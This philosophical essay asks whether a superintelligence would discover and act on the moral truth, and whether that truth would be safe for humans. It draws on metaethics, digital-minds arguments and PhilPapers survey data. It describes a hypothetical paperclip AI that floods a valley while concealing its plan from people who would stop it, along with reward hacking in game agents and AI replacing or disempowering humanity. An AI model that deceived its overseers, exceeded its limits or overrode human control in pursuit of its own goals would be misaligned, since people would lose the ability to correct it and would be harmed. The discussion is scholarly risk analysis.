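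Imagine an AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips. It has studied everything people have written about right and wrong, and it can predict perfectly which acts they would call wrong after careful thought. Suppose those judgments are correct. The AI plans to flood an inhabited valley to power a factory. If anyone asked about such a plan, it would explain why the plan was wrong better than any professor of ethics could. It predicts that people would try to stop the plan if they heard about it, so it floods the valley without telling anyone.

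Philosophers could describe the AI's behavior in different ways, but the harm to the people in the valley is the same under each description. An externalist could say that the AI knew the flood was wrong and didn't care. A strong internalist would say that it never judged the flood wrong and used the word only to report what other people call wrong, as an atheist might use "sacred" when telling a tourist which cows to leave alone. R. M. Hare called this the "inverted commas" sense of a word. Someone who agreed with Smith could say that the AI did judge the flood wrong but was practically irrational.

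However, the choice between internalism and externalism does affect how to estimate access and motivation. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a superintelligence has a 60% chance of being able to tell right from wrong as well as the AI in the example can, and a 30% chance of caring enough to act on it if so. An externalist would put access at 60% and motivation at 30%, for a joint probability of 18%. Someone who thinks that true moral knowledge always leads to action would say that an AI which doesn't act on morality doesn't know it, and would put access at 18% and motivation at 100%, which also gives 18%. A person who becomes convinced of internalism and raises the figure for motivation therefore has to lower the figure for access to match. It is simpler to say that the AI in the example has access but lacks motivation.

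Dung's argument is weaker against philosophers such as John McDowell, who thinks that a person with enough moral insight sees what a situation requires and is moved by seeing it. On this view, an AI that gained this special kind of understanding would change. But Bostrom's doubt still applies, because the AI in the example has no use for such understanding, and its intelligence doesn't guarantee that it would develop it.

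### Amoralists and intelligent psychopaths

Externalists often appeal to the amoralist, an imagined person who makes moral judgments but is completely indifferent to them. If such a person is possible, simple internalism is false. Internalists usually reply that the amoralist is insincere or doesn't really understand moral words. For example, a criminal hoping for a shorter sentence may tell the judge he knows what he did was "wrong" and mean only that other people think so.

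That reply doesn't fit every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who spends twenty years helping the sick and poor because she thinks she ought to. Eventually she decides she has done enough. She still thinks she ought to help, but she no longer feels motivated to. She isn't depressed, and she knows what "ought" means.

Some internalists deal with such cases by saying that a moral judgment can lack motivation if it is suitably connected to other judgments that do motivate, such as the woman's own earlier judgments or those of her community. This may save internalism, but it makes internalism even weaker support for the hope that an AI would become moral. An AI could count as making real moral judgments because the people who taught it moral language cared about morality, even if the AI didn't.

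Most laypeople seem to think amoralists are possible. When the philosopher Shaun Nichols asked laypeople about psychopaths, most said that psychopaths can understand moral requirements without being motivated to follow them. Strandberg and Björklund, in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, also found that laypeople's intuitions gave surprisingly little support to the best-known versions of internalism. But these studies are mainly evidence about how people use phrases like "moral judgment", so they can't settle how an AI would behave.

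Studies of real people who seem to be amoralists are more relevant. Roskies cites patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain. They score normally on tests of intelligence and moral reasoning but have trouble acting on what they say is right. They also don't show the changes in skin conductance that most people show in response to emotionally charged stimuli, which Roskies takes as a sign that motivation is missing. The philosophers Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine reply that these patients may be motivated, or may lack moral concepts. Roskies admits that the evidence is inconclusive, because nobody has yet done the best-designed tests.

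Psychopaths are the more familiar example, but they may not be amoralists in the philosophical sense. Some research suggests that they are worse than other people at distinguishing moral rules, such as the rule against hitting people, from conventions, such as the rule against talking in class. Kennett and Fine argue that psychopaths' moral statements are too inconsistent to show a real grasp of moral concepts. If so, internalists can say that psychopaths don't make moral judgments.

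This defence of internalism gives little reason to expect that moral knowledge would move an AI to act. Psychopaths may misclassify acts because children learn morality partly through their emotional reactions to other people's distress. An AI could learn the same distinctions from books, without having those reactions. A superintelligence with access to the moral truth would not misclassify acts, so it could be a much clearer case of an amoralist than any human psychopath.

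If externalists are right, whether moral knowledge moves an AI depends on what else the AI wants. The philosopher David Brink suggests that people act morally so reliably because sympathy, or something like it, is a deep part of human psychology. An AI might lack sympathy but still have what the philosopher Sigrún Svavarsdóttir calls the desire to be moral. Smith objects to explaining human goodness through a desire to do whatever turns out to be right. He thinks a good person cares directly about things like justice and her friends' welfare, and that caring only about doing right would be a "fetish".

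This fetish would be welcome in a superintelligence, though, because the AI would act on its moral discoveries. Developers might produce it by accident if they tried to teach an AI good values and got them wrong but still gave it a sincere wish to do right. This seems more likely than moral knowledge motivating every possible mind. But the wish would depend on how people train the AI, so intelligence alone wouldn't provide it.

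### Can reason criticise a goal?

The hope that moral knowledge would move a superintelligence to act would be more plausible if an agent's final goals could be irrational, and not just its plans for reaching them. The standard test case is Parfit's imagined man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. If he is irrational even though his facts and logic are right, then some goals are irrational in themselves, and perhaps a better reasoner would give them up.

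Sharon Street has defended the man. Her blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes two interpretations of his attitude. In the first, his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he is happy to have an agonising operation the next day, and on Tuesday he desperately tries to cancel it. He then resembles two people fighting over the same body more than one irrational person.

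In the second interpretation, the man, whom Street calls Indy, is still indifferent when Tuesday comes. He feels pain on Tuesdays with the detachment of a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals, so he doesn't really suffer. That makes his preference look sensible, but it also means the preference isn't really about Tuesdays. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain.

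The post therefore proposes a harder choice. Indy can suffer intensely on Tuesday, while a machine makes him think it is Wednesday so that his detachment doesn't protect him. Or he can suffer moderately on Wednesday. If he picks Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he picks Tuesday, he chooses to suffer more because of the name of a day, and he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

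Parfit's example is a good argument that goals can be irrational, but it doesn't show that intelligence would correct them. If the man in the example is irrational, then irrational goals can survive full information and excellent planning, which is what Bostrom's argument requires. A paperclip maximiser might be irrational in the same way and still be just as dangerous.

Smith's early work offered a way to close this gap. In *The Moral Problem*, he argued that people can criticise desires for being incoherent or arbitrary, or for resting on a failure to imagine things vividly, and that something is desirable only if everyone whose desires were immune to such criticism would want it. If all rational agents would agree on what is desirable, a paperclip maximiser that improved its desires through reasoning would end up wanting what everyone else would want after doing the same.

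Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, now says that this approach leads to a dead end. He argues instead from the nature of agency that all reflective agents, which can know what the world is like and satisfy their desires in it, are subject to certain moral requirements. A superintelligence would presumably be such an agent. But agents can break requirements that apply to them, as speeding drivers do, so the new argument would also have to show that a superintelligence would comply.

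### Müller and Cannon against Häggström

Müller and Cannon charge that the argument for AI catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. They support this by asking where an AI's reflection would stop. A chess program that knows only chess is harmless, but it becomes dangerous when it can think beyond the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. They see no reason why a program that can do that couldn't also ask whether winning is worth so much.

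Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who worry about AI expect it to think that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning, but not that keeping promises is better than breaking them or that some things are more important than Go. Müller and Cannon find this division arbitrary. They also compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who can decide to lose a battle to win the war.

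But the general gives up the battle because losing it helps her win the war, and a paperclip maximiser could give up lesser goals in the same way. A better example would be a general who decided that her side deserved to lose.

Häggström replies that the Go program could consider all of these thoughts. Being able to consider a thought is different from being able to conclude that it is true, and greater intelligence can make false conclusions harder to reach, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the claim that keeping promises is better, all else being equal, is false. If it means something like "breaks fewer of the Ten Commandments", the program can accept the claim and still have no reason to care.

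Häggström also agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, though he doesn't know how often it would. A superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips would need some standard for comparing that goal with another, such as protecting ecosystems. It would judge each goal by how many paperclips would result from pursuing it, so it would almost always keep the goal it has.

He describes an exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the paperclip maximiser and every paperclip it can find unless the maximiser adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. In return, the other AI will maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser accepts, but only because doing so serves its old goal.

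The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't just see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its final goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not to maximise them. He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal of making paperclips. If every sufficiently intelligent agent must learn and obey the moral truth, no superintelligence could have such a goal.

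Häggström's argument shows that an AI with a truly fixed goal would have no reason of its own to replace it with a moral one, but it can't show that superintelligences would have fixed goals. Müller and Cannon point out that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result, so it is reasonable to ask for evidence that a superintelligence would be different.

Dung offers two possible differences between people and AIs. One is that people's truly final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they don't revise. This isn't convincing, since hunger strikers have starved themselves to death for a cause. He also suggests, more plausibly, that developers may give AIs their goals through a process that doesn't depend on the AIs' reasoning, while people's goals and reasoning may develop together.

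Bostrom thinks people often let their values change because they don't know exactly what those values are. Häggström similarly attributes people's flexibility to confusion about what they want. An AI might have the same trouble if its training left it with a confused mix of half-formed goals. Reflection could then change its goals a great deal, but the AI would still have to judge possible goals by what it already found attractive. Whether it became moral would therefore depend on whether the original mix included something like concern for others.

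### Railton on learning skill and morality together

Peter Railton suggests that moral learning and general learning are closely connected. His suggestion avoids most of these difficulties because it is about how minds develop, not what every possible mind must be like. Part of his evidence is that psychopaths have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If he is right, a superintelligence's sensitivity to moral considerations would be hard to remove without damaging its other abilities.

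Dung replies that being good at moral reasoning isn't the same as having moral goals. An AI could write the best ethics papers even if its only goal were to make paperclips. This answers Railton if responding to a moral consideration means only recognising it. But we wouldn't usually say that someone who noticed a child drowning and felt no urge to help had responded properly. If Railton means that learning to be intelligent also involves learning to care, Dung's distinction between ability and motivation doesn't refute him.

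The historical evidence that intelligence produces concern for others is weak. Dung cites computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, and that most leading researchers left Germany and Austria. But many of those who left, including Einstein, were Jewish and in danger. The scientists also had human emotions and upbringings, so their example can't show that intelligence would produce concern for others in a mind that starts with none.

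Dung's evidence against a link comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which an AI learns to maximise a score that its developers have chosen. Developers can train a system to excel at maximising almost any score, however pointless. Some game-playing AIs became very good at collecting points endlessly by going round in circles instead of playing the game as intended. But a system can master many games without understanding people at all, and Dung leaves open whether such training would still work for the enormous range of real tasks that a superintelligence could do.

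A superintelligence would probably need to understand people very well, and humans learn to do this partly by caring about one another. But con artists also understand people well, and they use that understanding to rob them. An AI trained to predict human writing has to predict cruel characters as well as kind ones, and it could do so without sharing the motives of either. Railton's suggestion gives a reason to think that moral motivation could arise in training, but it doesn't show that this motivation would be strong enough to restrain an AI that had something to gain by harming people. Present models sometimes do things they call wrong, which suggests that the motivation might not be strong enough.

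## Arguments on whether the moral truth would be good for humanity

If a superintelligence knows the moral truth and always acts on it, whether people survive depends on what that truth is. Some respectable moral theories have alarming implications once somebody can turn a planet into something more valuable. Few moral claims seem more certain than that killing everyone is wrong, but people formed their moral views in a world where nobody had that power.

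An AI that followed the moral truth would also have no duty to respect human values that conflict with that truth. Sekatskaya says such an AI would be morally obliged to disobey people whenever their demands were wrong, including, she expects, a demand that it serve them as a mere tool. As Hendrycks points out, neither the public nor moral philosophers agree on which moral code is best, so it makes sense to ask what an AI would do under each of the main ones.

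### What an impartial maximiser would do

Impartial consequentialism holds that the right act is the one with the best overall results, counting everyone's good equally. Hedonistic utilitarianism is a simple version. Hendrycks imagines an AI that accepts this version and controls American military technology. It would want people to be happy, but it might decide that humans take up too much space and energy, and that replacing them with AIs would be the most efficient way to increase pleasure.

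In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers giving an AI the goal of doing whatever is morally right and leaving it to work out what that is. The proposal is a good test of the content condition because it assumes that the other three hold. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, the AI would turn people and everything else in reach into "hedonium", Bostrom's word for matter arranged to produce the most pleasure. He also considers a weaker goal of doing what humanity would want on reflection, as long as that is morally permissible. This helps if morality sets a few basic limits and otherwise leaves people free, but not if the only permissible act is the best one.

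In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) explain why humans would probably be a poor use of resources. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary", and they describe many ways digital minds could become one. Computers can copy software quickly, and digital minds could think thousands of times faster than people, so each could experience thousands of years of life in one year. They would also need little energy. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life.

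Digital minds might also feel more pleasure. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal affects its reproduction nearly as much, so evolution may have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Engineers could design minds without this imbalance. The argument also does not depend on hedonism. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, engineers could build minds whose wants are easy to satisfy. If it consists in knowledge, friendship and achievement, digital minds could have more of those too.

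Shulman and Bostrom conclude that once super-beneficiaries exist, simple utilitarianism would require people to give them everything and "let humanity perish", unless humans were still useful. The argument assumes that digital minds can be conscious, or at least that their interests can matter morally. If neither is true, the argument is much weaker, though a hedonistic AI might still favor vats of brain tissue engineered for pleasure over people.

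*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to conflate the claim that a single digital mind could have stronger interests than a person with the claim that digital minds could outweigh people by outnumbering them. A utilitarian can ignore the difference, because ten small benefits add up to one large one. But many other philosophers think that no number of small benefits can justify killing someone, so for them the argument needs digital minds that each have more at stake than a person.

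Some consequentialists could avoid these conclusions by denying that there is any moral reason to create new happy beings. Under this "person-affecting" view, an AI would have no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and would have a duty not to create them if they would harm existing people. However, Shulman and Bostrom note that a strict version implies that people have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, so most people would reject it. The view also stops protecting humans once super-beneficiaries exist, because their interests then count too.

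### Extinction without killing

A moral argument for human extinction doesn't have to involve killing anyone. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* starts from the common belief that it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small benefit to ourselves, even if our choice changed which people were born later. He thinks anyone who accepts this should also accept that we ought to make future lives much better when this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us.

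Human lives could be much better. People age, fall ill, treat each other cruelly and want things they can't have. Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial creatures with rich inner lives and without these defects. If those creatures also need fewer resources, he argues, the good and decent thing would be to let them replace us. He rules out forcing this on anyone. Each human generation could be smaller than the last, and the final one would have its artificial successors for company. He doesn't say that refusing would be wrong.

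Shiller answers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity by saying that artificial creatures could be far more varied than people, and that a token number of humans could live on in small communities. His claim that people would lose little by being replaced is harder to accept, because many people want grandchildren and want their language, religion or town to outlast them. Shiller thinks attachment to one's own species resembles bias towards one's own race, but a person can want her family to continue without thinking that other families matter less. Shiller says that readers could treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

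In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligence that shares human values and wants to help. It studies conscious creatures and finds that their lives contain far more suffering and frustration than they realise. They don't notice because evolution gave them an "existence bias", a drive to keep existing under almost any circumstances. The AI also observes that people consider helping someone who is suffering more urgent than making a happy person happier, and infers that reducing suffering is their deepest value. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that it would be best if no more conscious beings were born on Earth.

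Metzinger doesn't predict this or give it a probability. He says the premise about suffering might be false, and that an AI might instead help people change their brains so that their lives became clearly worth living. Anti-natalists, who think it is wrong to bring people into existence, generally don't support killing those who already exist. But Metzinger expects humans would immediately declare war on an AI that reached the anti-natalist conclusion, so the ending might not be peaceful.

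Because the thought experiment doesn't assume moral realism, it is vulnerable to an objection Gloor raises in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*. Gloor doubts that there is one correct way to teach an AI ethics. The AI's answer would depend on whether its makers told it to infer people's values from their choices or from what they would want if better informed, and on how it resolved inconsistencies in those values. It could reach a conclusion that nearly everyone rejects only if its instructions allowed that. Gloor also thinks Metzinger leaves out people's life goals by considering only how their experiences feel.

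If moral realism is true, though, an AI could discover a moral truth that nearly everyone rejects, whatever its makers intended. Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, considers the case where hedonistic utilitarianism is true and every sentient being suffers more than it enjoys. The best possible total of pleasure minus suffering would then be zero, and an AI that followed the moral truth would exterminate all sentient life to reach it. Häggström and many others report being mostly happy, but he suspects that evolution could have deluded them.

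Some possible minds could very likely have lives worth living, especially if engineers could design minds to enjoy themselves. An AI that could create such minds would have a reason to fill the universe with them instead of leaving it empty. This would be a better outcome overall but no better for humans, because the AI would still have a reason to replace them.

### Theories that forbid killing

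Deontologists think some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Most would say that killing everyone to make room for happier beings is such an act. A superintelligence that followed Immanuel Kant's ethics would have a duty not to kill people or lie to them. But as Hendrycks notes, it would not necessarily care whether they flourished.

People might not survive even if AIs refrained from killing them. If digital minds multiplied until their wages only just covered their running costs, humans who had to compete with them for work might earn too little to eat. An AI could keep every promise and never touch anyone, yet outbid people for farmland and electricity. People who already owned property would be safer, but everyone else would need help. Shulman and Bostrom say that deontological theories often forbid taking other people's possessions to benefit someone else, and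 treat giving away one's own as admirable but not required.

Treating digital minds and humans equally could harm humans. Governments might respond to mass unemployment by paying everyone a basic income, but if digital minds had the same claim to it as people, their numbers would drive the payment below what a human needs to survive. Equal votes would give digital minds control of taxes and property law. Shulman and Bostrom suggest limiting how fast digital minds can reproduce. They argue that this needn't be unfair, because governments would surely restrict human reproduction too if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine.

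Contractualists think that right and wrong depend on rules that people would agree to under suitable conditions. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. People could reasonably reject a rule that let an AI kill them, so this version seems safe if humans' objections count. However, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that AIs committed to helping the worst-off members of society might eventually stop counting humans as members, much as many humans exclude livestock.

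Other versions treat morality as a bargain for mutual advantage. Shulman and Bostrom observe that this view could entitle humans to a large share of resources while humans are more powerful than digital minds, but warn that it comes close to "might makes right". Humans would have little bargaining power against a superintelligence, so this kind of morality might entitle them to almost nothing.

Virtue ethicists ask how a person of good character would act. A just, kind and honest AI would be very unlikely to exterminate anyone. But good character also includes acting on one's own judgment, and a virtuous AI might take power from people who were misusing it. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained some models to follow a constitution for a virtuous agent, others to follow one for a subordinate agent, and others to be generically helpful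 and harmless. They tested whether the models would endorse or adopt behaviors that would endanger humanity if a much more powerful AI engaged in them. Training for subordination substantially reduced those behaviors but made it easier for users to induce the models to do other harmful things. The researchers found a trade-off between lowering existential risk and giving an AI the outlook that would be good for its own well-being.

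This experiment tested written descriptions of virtue, so it can't show what true virtue would require. But it suggests that an AI with an admirable character might still refuse to leave humans in charge.

Most of these theories condemn killing, which is good reason to think the moral truth does too. But counting theories is a poor way to estimate how likely that is, because theories differ in how plausible they are and how many philosophers support them. The theories that condemn killing also differ in how much else they would have an AI do for people.

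### Would an AI spare people because it is cheap?

An AI that wanted to fill the universe with pleasure could still leave some of it to people. Bostrom suggests turning everything within reach into hedonium except the Milky Way. About a hundred billion galaxies would then be devoted to pleasure, and humanity would have one, where its civilisations could last for billions of years. He is inclined to prefer this to complete conversion. He admits that this means not giving morality absolute priority, but thinks it is consistent with giving morality great weight.

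Häggström disagrees. The other galaxies would be full of hedonium either way, so he thinks the choice should depend only on what happens in the Milky Way. Sparing it might mean that 10<sup>24</sup> beings live there instead of 10<sup>45</sup> even happier ones. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, that would be a far greater wrong than anything people have ever done. Pointing to the other galaxies to justify this would be like excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive. He still shares Bostrom's preference for sparing the Milky Way, but says he doesn't know what he would do if the choice were his.

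Häggström's objection is strong if every extra happy being adds the same amount of value. An AI that accepted such a theory would have the same reason to convert the last galaxy into happy beings as the first. If extra happy beings add less and less value once there are very many of them, the last galaxy might contribute almost nothing, and even a small reason to spare people could outweigh it. Sparing humanity would take only a small share of the available resources, but this protects people only if the true morality has such diminishing returns or gives some independent weight to human lives.

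Shulman and Bostrom propose a similar compromise, in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% of resources and humans receive 0.01%. A utilitarian would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might consider it at least 90% as good as having everything themselves, because advanced technology would make even their small share enormous. The compromise is attractive to people deciding what kind of future to build, but it would have to last after digital minds became far more powerful than humans, and an unaligned superintelligence would not have agreed to it.

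Moral uncertainty is another reason to spare people. Killing everyone is irreversible, so an AI that might be wrong about ethics should hesitate to do it. *Absolutist AI* (2023) makes the related point that even people who are confident that no moral rule is absolute might have reason to give an AI some absolute constraints, in cases where breaking them would be especially serious and bring relatively little benefit.

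How much moral uncertainty protects humans depends on how the AI compares moral theories. Suppose it is almost certain of hedonistic utilitarianism but gives some credence to a theory on which killing humanity would be the worst possible act. If it measures each theory's loss as a fraction of what is at stake on that theory, the loss from sparing the Milky Way is about one part in a hundred billion under utilitarianism. The AI should then spare people even if it gives the other theory only a one-in-a-million chance. If it counts lives instead, 10<sup>45</sup> happy beings would outweigh any concern for a few billion people. Shulman and Bostrom say either result is possible, depending on how one handles uncertainty, though they find it more plausible to set something aside for humans.

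Moral uncertainty could protect people while the AI was still investigating, but it would offer little protection once the first three conditions hold, because the AI would then know the moral truth. If the AI became certain that it should replace people, this protection would end.

### If killing everyone were right

Dung suggests that if morality required human extinction, perhaps people ought not to resist it. Müller and Cannon say that nobody who warns about AI holds both that extinction might be ethically best and that they would be sad about it. Häggström replies that Bostrom comes very close to saying this when he asks for a galaxy to be set aside for humanity.

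A universe full of joy would be much better than one full of paperclips, even if humans were absent from both, but this doesn't affect how likely people are to survive. Suppose a superintelligence knows and obeys the moral truth, and there is a 75% chance that the moral truth is safe for humans. The remaining 25% is the chance that the AI causes human extinction. Someone who doesn't count morally required extinction as a catastrophe would put the chance of catastrophe here at zero, but the chance of extinction would still be 25%.

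It also does not follow that people should give in to an AI that tells them their extinction is right, since the AI could be lying or mistaken. Suppose there is a 2% chance that morality requires human extinction, and that the AI would certainly discover this if it were true. Suppose also that if it were false, there would be a 10% chance that the AI would wrongly conclude it was true. An AI that announced this conclusion would be right only about one time in six.

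People might also be unable to check an AI's moral reasoning. Delacroix (2018), in *Taking Turing by surprise?*, argues that humans often change their moral views when an experience upsets their habits, while a machine would revise its views through reasoning alone. She expects the machine's outlook to move so far from ours that we probably couldn't understand it. People might therefore not be able to tell an AI that had surpassed human morality from one that had gone badly wrong.

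Even if the AI were right to replace humanity, people might still be entitled to resist. Some philosophers think communities may give priority to their own members over outsiders who matter just as much. Strict utilitarians would reject this, because they think everyone should work towards the same best outcome.

These disagreements are easier to follow with two separate definitions of catastrophe:

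- **Harm to humans:** AI kills all or nearly all people, brings about human extinction in some other way, or permanently takes away the survivors' control over their own lives. The AI's reasons make no difference, so this includes an extinction that it persuaded people to accept.
- **Loss of moral value:** the future turns out far worse than it could have been, judged by the true morality. This definition applies only if there is a true morality.

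An outcome can be a catastrophe in one sense without being a catastrophe in the other.

| | No great loss of moral value | Great loss of moral value |
|---|---|---|
| No harm to humans | People keep one galaxy and digital minds flourish in the others | People flourish but mistreat vast numbers of digital minds |
| Harm to humans | Hedonistic utilitarianism is true, and an AI replaces people with much happier minds | An AI kills everyone to make paperclips |

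Humanity could also lose a great deal of moral value by being cautious. Shulman and Bostrom say that many views that value creating good lives would count failing to create super-beneficiaries as an existential catastrophe, even if humans lived well without them.

The content condition matters if catastrophe is defined as harm to humans, but not if it is defined as a great loss of moral value. A superintelligence that knew the moral truth and had the power to carry it out would avoid a great loss of moral value whatever the truth was, so realism, access and motivation would be enough. Benign convergence has to prevent harm to humans, which also requires a moral truth that leaves people alive and in control of their own lives.

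## What surveys of philosophers say about each condition

The best evidence of what professional philosophers think about these conditions comes from two surveys that Bourget and Chalmers ran in 2009 and 2020 for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research. Bourget and Chalmers asked about moral realism and motivational internalism. They did not ask whether an AI could discover the moral truth or whether that truth would be good for humans, so the evidence on access and content is indirect.

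### How the surveys worked

In 2009, 931 philosophers from 99 departments, mostly leading ones in English-speaking countries, answered 30 questions. In 2020, Bourget and Chalmers invited a much broader group of 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 of them (23%) completed the survey. Everyone received 40 main questions and at least ten of another 60, and respondents could choose to answer all 100.

Each question listed two or more rival views. Respondents could accept a view or lean toward it. They could also endorse several views, write in another, or say that they were undecided or that the question was too unclear. The main 2020 percentages count accepting and leaning together. They leave out people who skipped a question or didn't know enough about it, and can add up to more than 100% because some people endorsed several views.

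The respondents were not a random sample. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were about 50% more common among them than among everyone invited, and women were about a quarter less common. Bourget and Chalmers reweighted the answers to correct for specialism and gender, which lowered the share of moral realists by only two percentage points. But reweighting can't correct for unmeasured differences. If only half of the philosophers who didn't respond are realists, the share among everyone invited is about 53%, rather than the survey's 62%.

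The respondents also had similar backgrounds. More than half worked in the United States, and 1,430 of the 1,785 placed themselves in the analytic tradition, the style of philosophy that dominates English-speaking universities. None of the questions came from non-Western philosophy.

### Realism

Of the 1,719 people who answered the question about moral realism in 2020, 62.1% accepted or leaned toward realism and 26.1% toward anti-realism, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. On the question about moral judgment, 69.3% favored cognitivism and 20.7% non-cognitivism.

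Realism may have become slightly more popular. In PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results* for 2009, 56.4% of respondents were realists. Comparing that figure with 62.1% is misleading, because it comes from a narrower set of departments and counts people who skipped the question. When PhilPapers compares similar departments and counts answers the same way, the share of realists rises from 56.4% to 59.9%.

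It is less clear what these philosophers were agreeing to. The question was only "Meta-ethics: moral realism or moral anti-realism?", and reference works define realism differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* counts people as anti-realists if they think moral properties exist but not objectively. Sayre-McCord (2026), in *Moral Realism*, defines realism less demandingly, as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of them are true. A constructivist, who thinks moral truth depends on people's attitudes, could be a realist under this second definition.

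About 1,000 respondents also answered a more detailed question about the nature of morality. Naturalist realism was the most popular answer, at 31.6%, followed by non-naturalism (26.6%) and constructivism (20.8%). Another 10.6% favored expressivism, the view that moral judgments express attitudes, and 5.3% favored error theory. The share of realists depends heavily on which of these views count as realism. The table's figures are somewhat too low because it includes only people who chose a single view.

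| What realism requires | Views that count | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Moral facts of their own kind | non-naturalism | 24% |
| Moral facts that don't depend on attitudes | non-naturalism and naturalist realism | 52% |
| Some true moral claims | non-naturalism, naturalist realism and constructivism | 70% |

The hope that a superintelligence would become moral depends on the realism in the middle row. Even 52% may overstate the share of philosophers who accept it, because some who call themselves naturalist realists may hold a view like Railton's, in which a person's good depends on their attitudes.

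People disagree about how much the ambiguity of "moral realism" matters. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that people mean such different things by the term that it is mostly useless. The rules of baseball, for example, are subjective in the sense that people invented them, but a player can't change them at will. Two philosophers could agree that morality is like this and still give opposite answers to the survey question. A commenter who researches what laypeople think about the nature of morality replies that philosophers' definitions don't vary nearly that much. The commenter believes most of the realists hold the strong view, and considers this a sign that something is wrong with academic philosophy.

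The answers on cognitivism may also be less stable than they look. Among respondents who took a side, 80% chose cognitivism when that question came before one about whether concepts are innate, and 61% did when it came after. The two questions have no obvious connection. Bourget and Chalmers compared thousands of pairs of questions and had not predicted this result, so they leave open whether it is a coincidence.

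### Access

The survey question closest to the access condition is whether two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. Of the 995 philosophers who answered it, 70.2% thought they can and 19.4% thought they can't. If the majority is right and this applies to ethics, two superintelligences could consider all the same arguments and reach different moral views without either reasoning badly. Yetter Chappell's view that many false moralities are coherent implies the same.

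However, the question wasn't specifically about ethics. Some respondents may have been thinking of cases like two detectives who reasonably suspect different people, where one is still wrong and a better detective might find evidence that settles the case. A philosopher could also think that rational people can disagree about a few finely balanced questions but that any good reasoner would see that cruelty is wrong. The 70% figure is therefore only a weak reason to lower an estimate of access.

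Other answers are more encouraging. Non-naturalists think that an AI would have to discover moral facts by thought alone, and 72.8% of respondents believed in a priori knowledge, which doesn't rest on experience. Asked how much philosophical knowledge there is, 56.2% said "a lot" and 32.5% "a little". Fewer said there has been a lot of progress in philosophy (41.7%), while 46.6% said there has been a little. But these questions cover all of philosophy, and someone could think that philosophers know a lot about logic and very little about right and wrong.

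The respondents were also divided about philosophical methods. About half (49.5%) considered intuition-based philosophy one of the most useful methods, while 29.0% rejected it or leaned against it. An AI might need the right intuitions to learn about morality, and might also need to be conscious. In 2020, 39.2% of those asked thought some future AI systems would be conscious, while 26.8% rejected this or leaned against it.

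*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reports a separate survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. The vast majority believed that some people are moral experts and that training in philosophy helps people become one. This suggests most philosophers think careful study improves moral judgment. But they were partly judging the value of their own profession, and the experts they had in mind were humans, who begin with human moral feelings. Constructivists can also believe in moral experts, so the result doesn't show that these philosophers think anyone can discover moral truths independent of human attitudes.

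### Motivation

Philosophers are almost evenly split over internalism. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show that in 2020, 41.0% accepted or leaned toward it and 39.3% favored externalism. Of those who answered, 11.7% were undecided and 6.3% found the question too unclear. Another 356 people skipped it or said they didn't know enough about it, compared with 66 for the question about realism.

Externalism has become more common since 2009. In comparable departments, the share of internalists fell from 34.9% to 29.6% and the share of externalists rose from 29.8% to 33.2%. (These figures are lower because the totals include everyone who skipped the question.) This was one of the largest changes on any question that appeared in both surveys.

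Among people who answered both surveys, internalism and externalism were tied in 2009 and again in 2020, so the overall change doesn't seem to be due to philosophers changing their minds. New people joining the profession may explain it, or externalists may have been more willing to respond the second time. Either way, the change is weak evidence that the arguments for externalism have become more convincing.

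Neither percentage is an estimate of how likely moral knowledge is to control an AI's behavior, because an AI could override its moral motivation even if internalism is true, and could still want to do what is right if externalism is true.

The question about practical reason bears more closely on whether an agent's final goals can be irrational. Of the 888 people who answered it, 38.7% favored an Aristotelian view, 30.6% a Humean view and 18.9% a Kantian view. On the Humean view, a paperclip maximiser has no reason to stop making paperclips unless it also wants something else.

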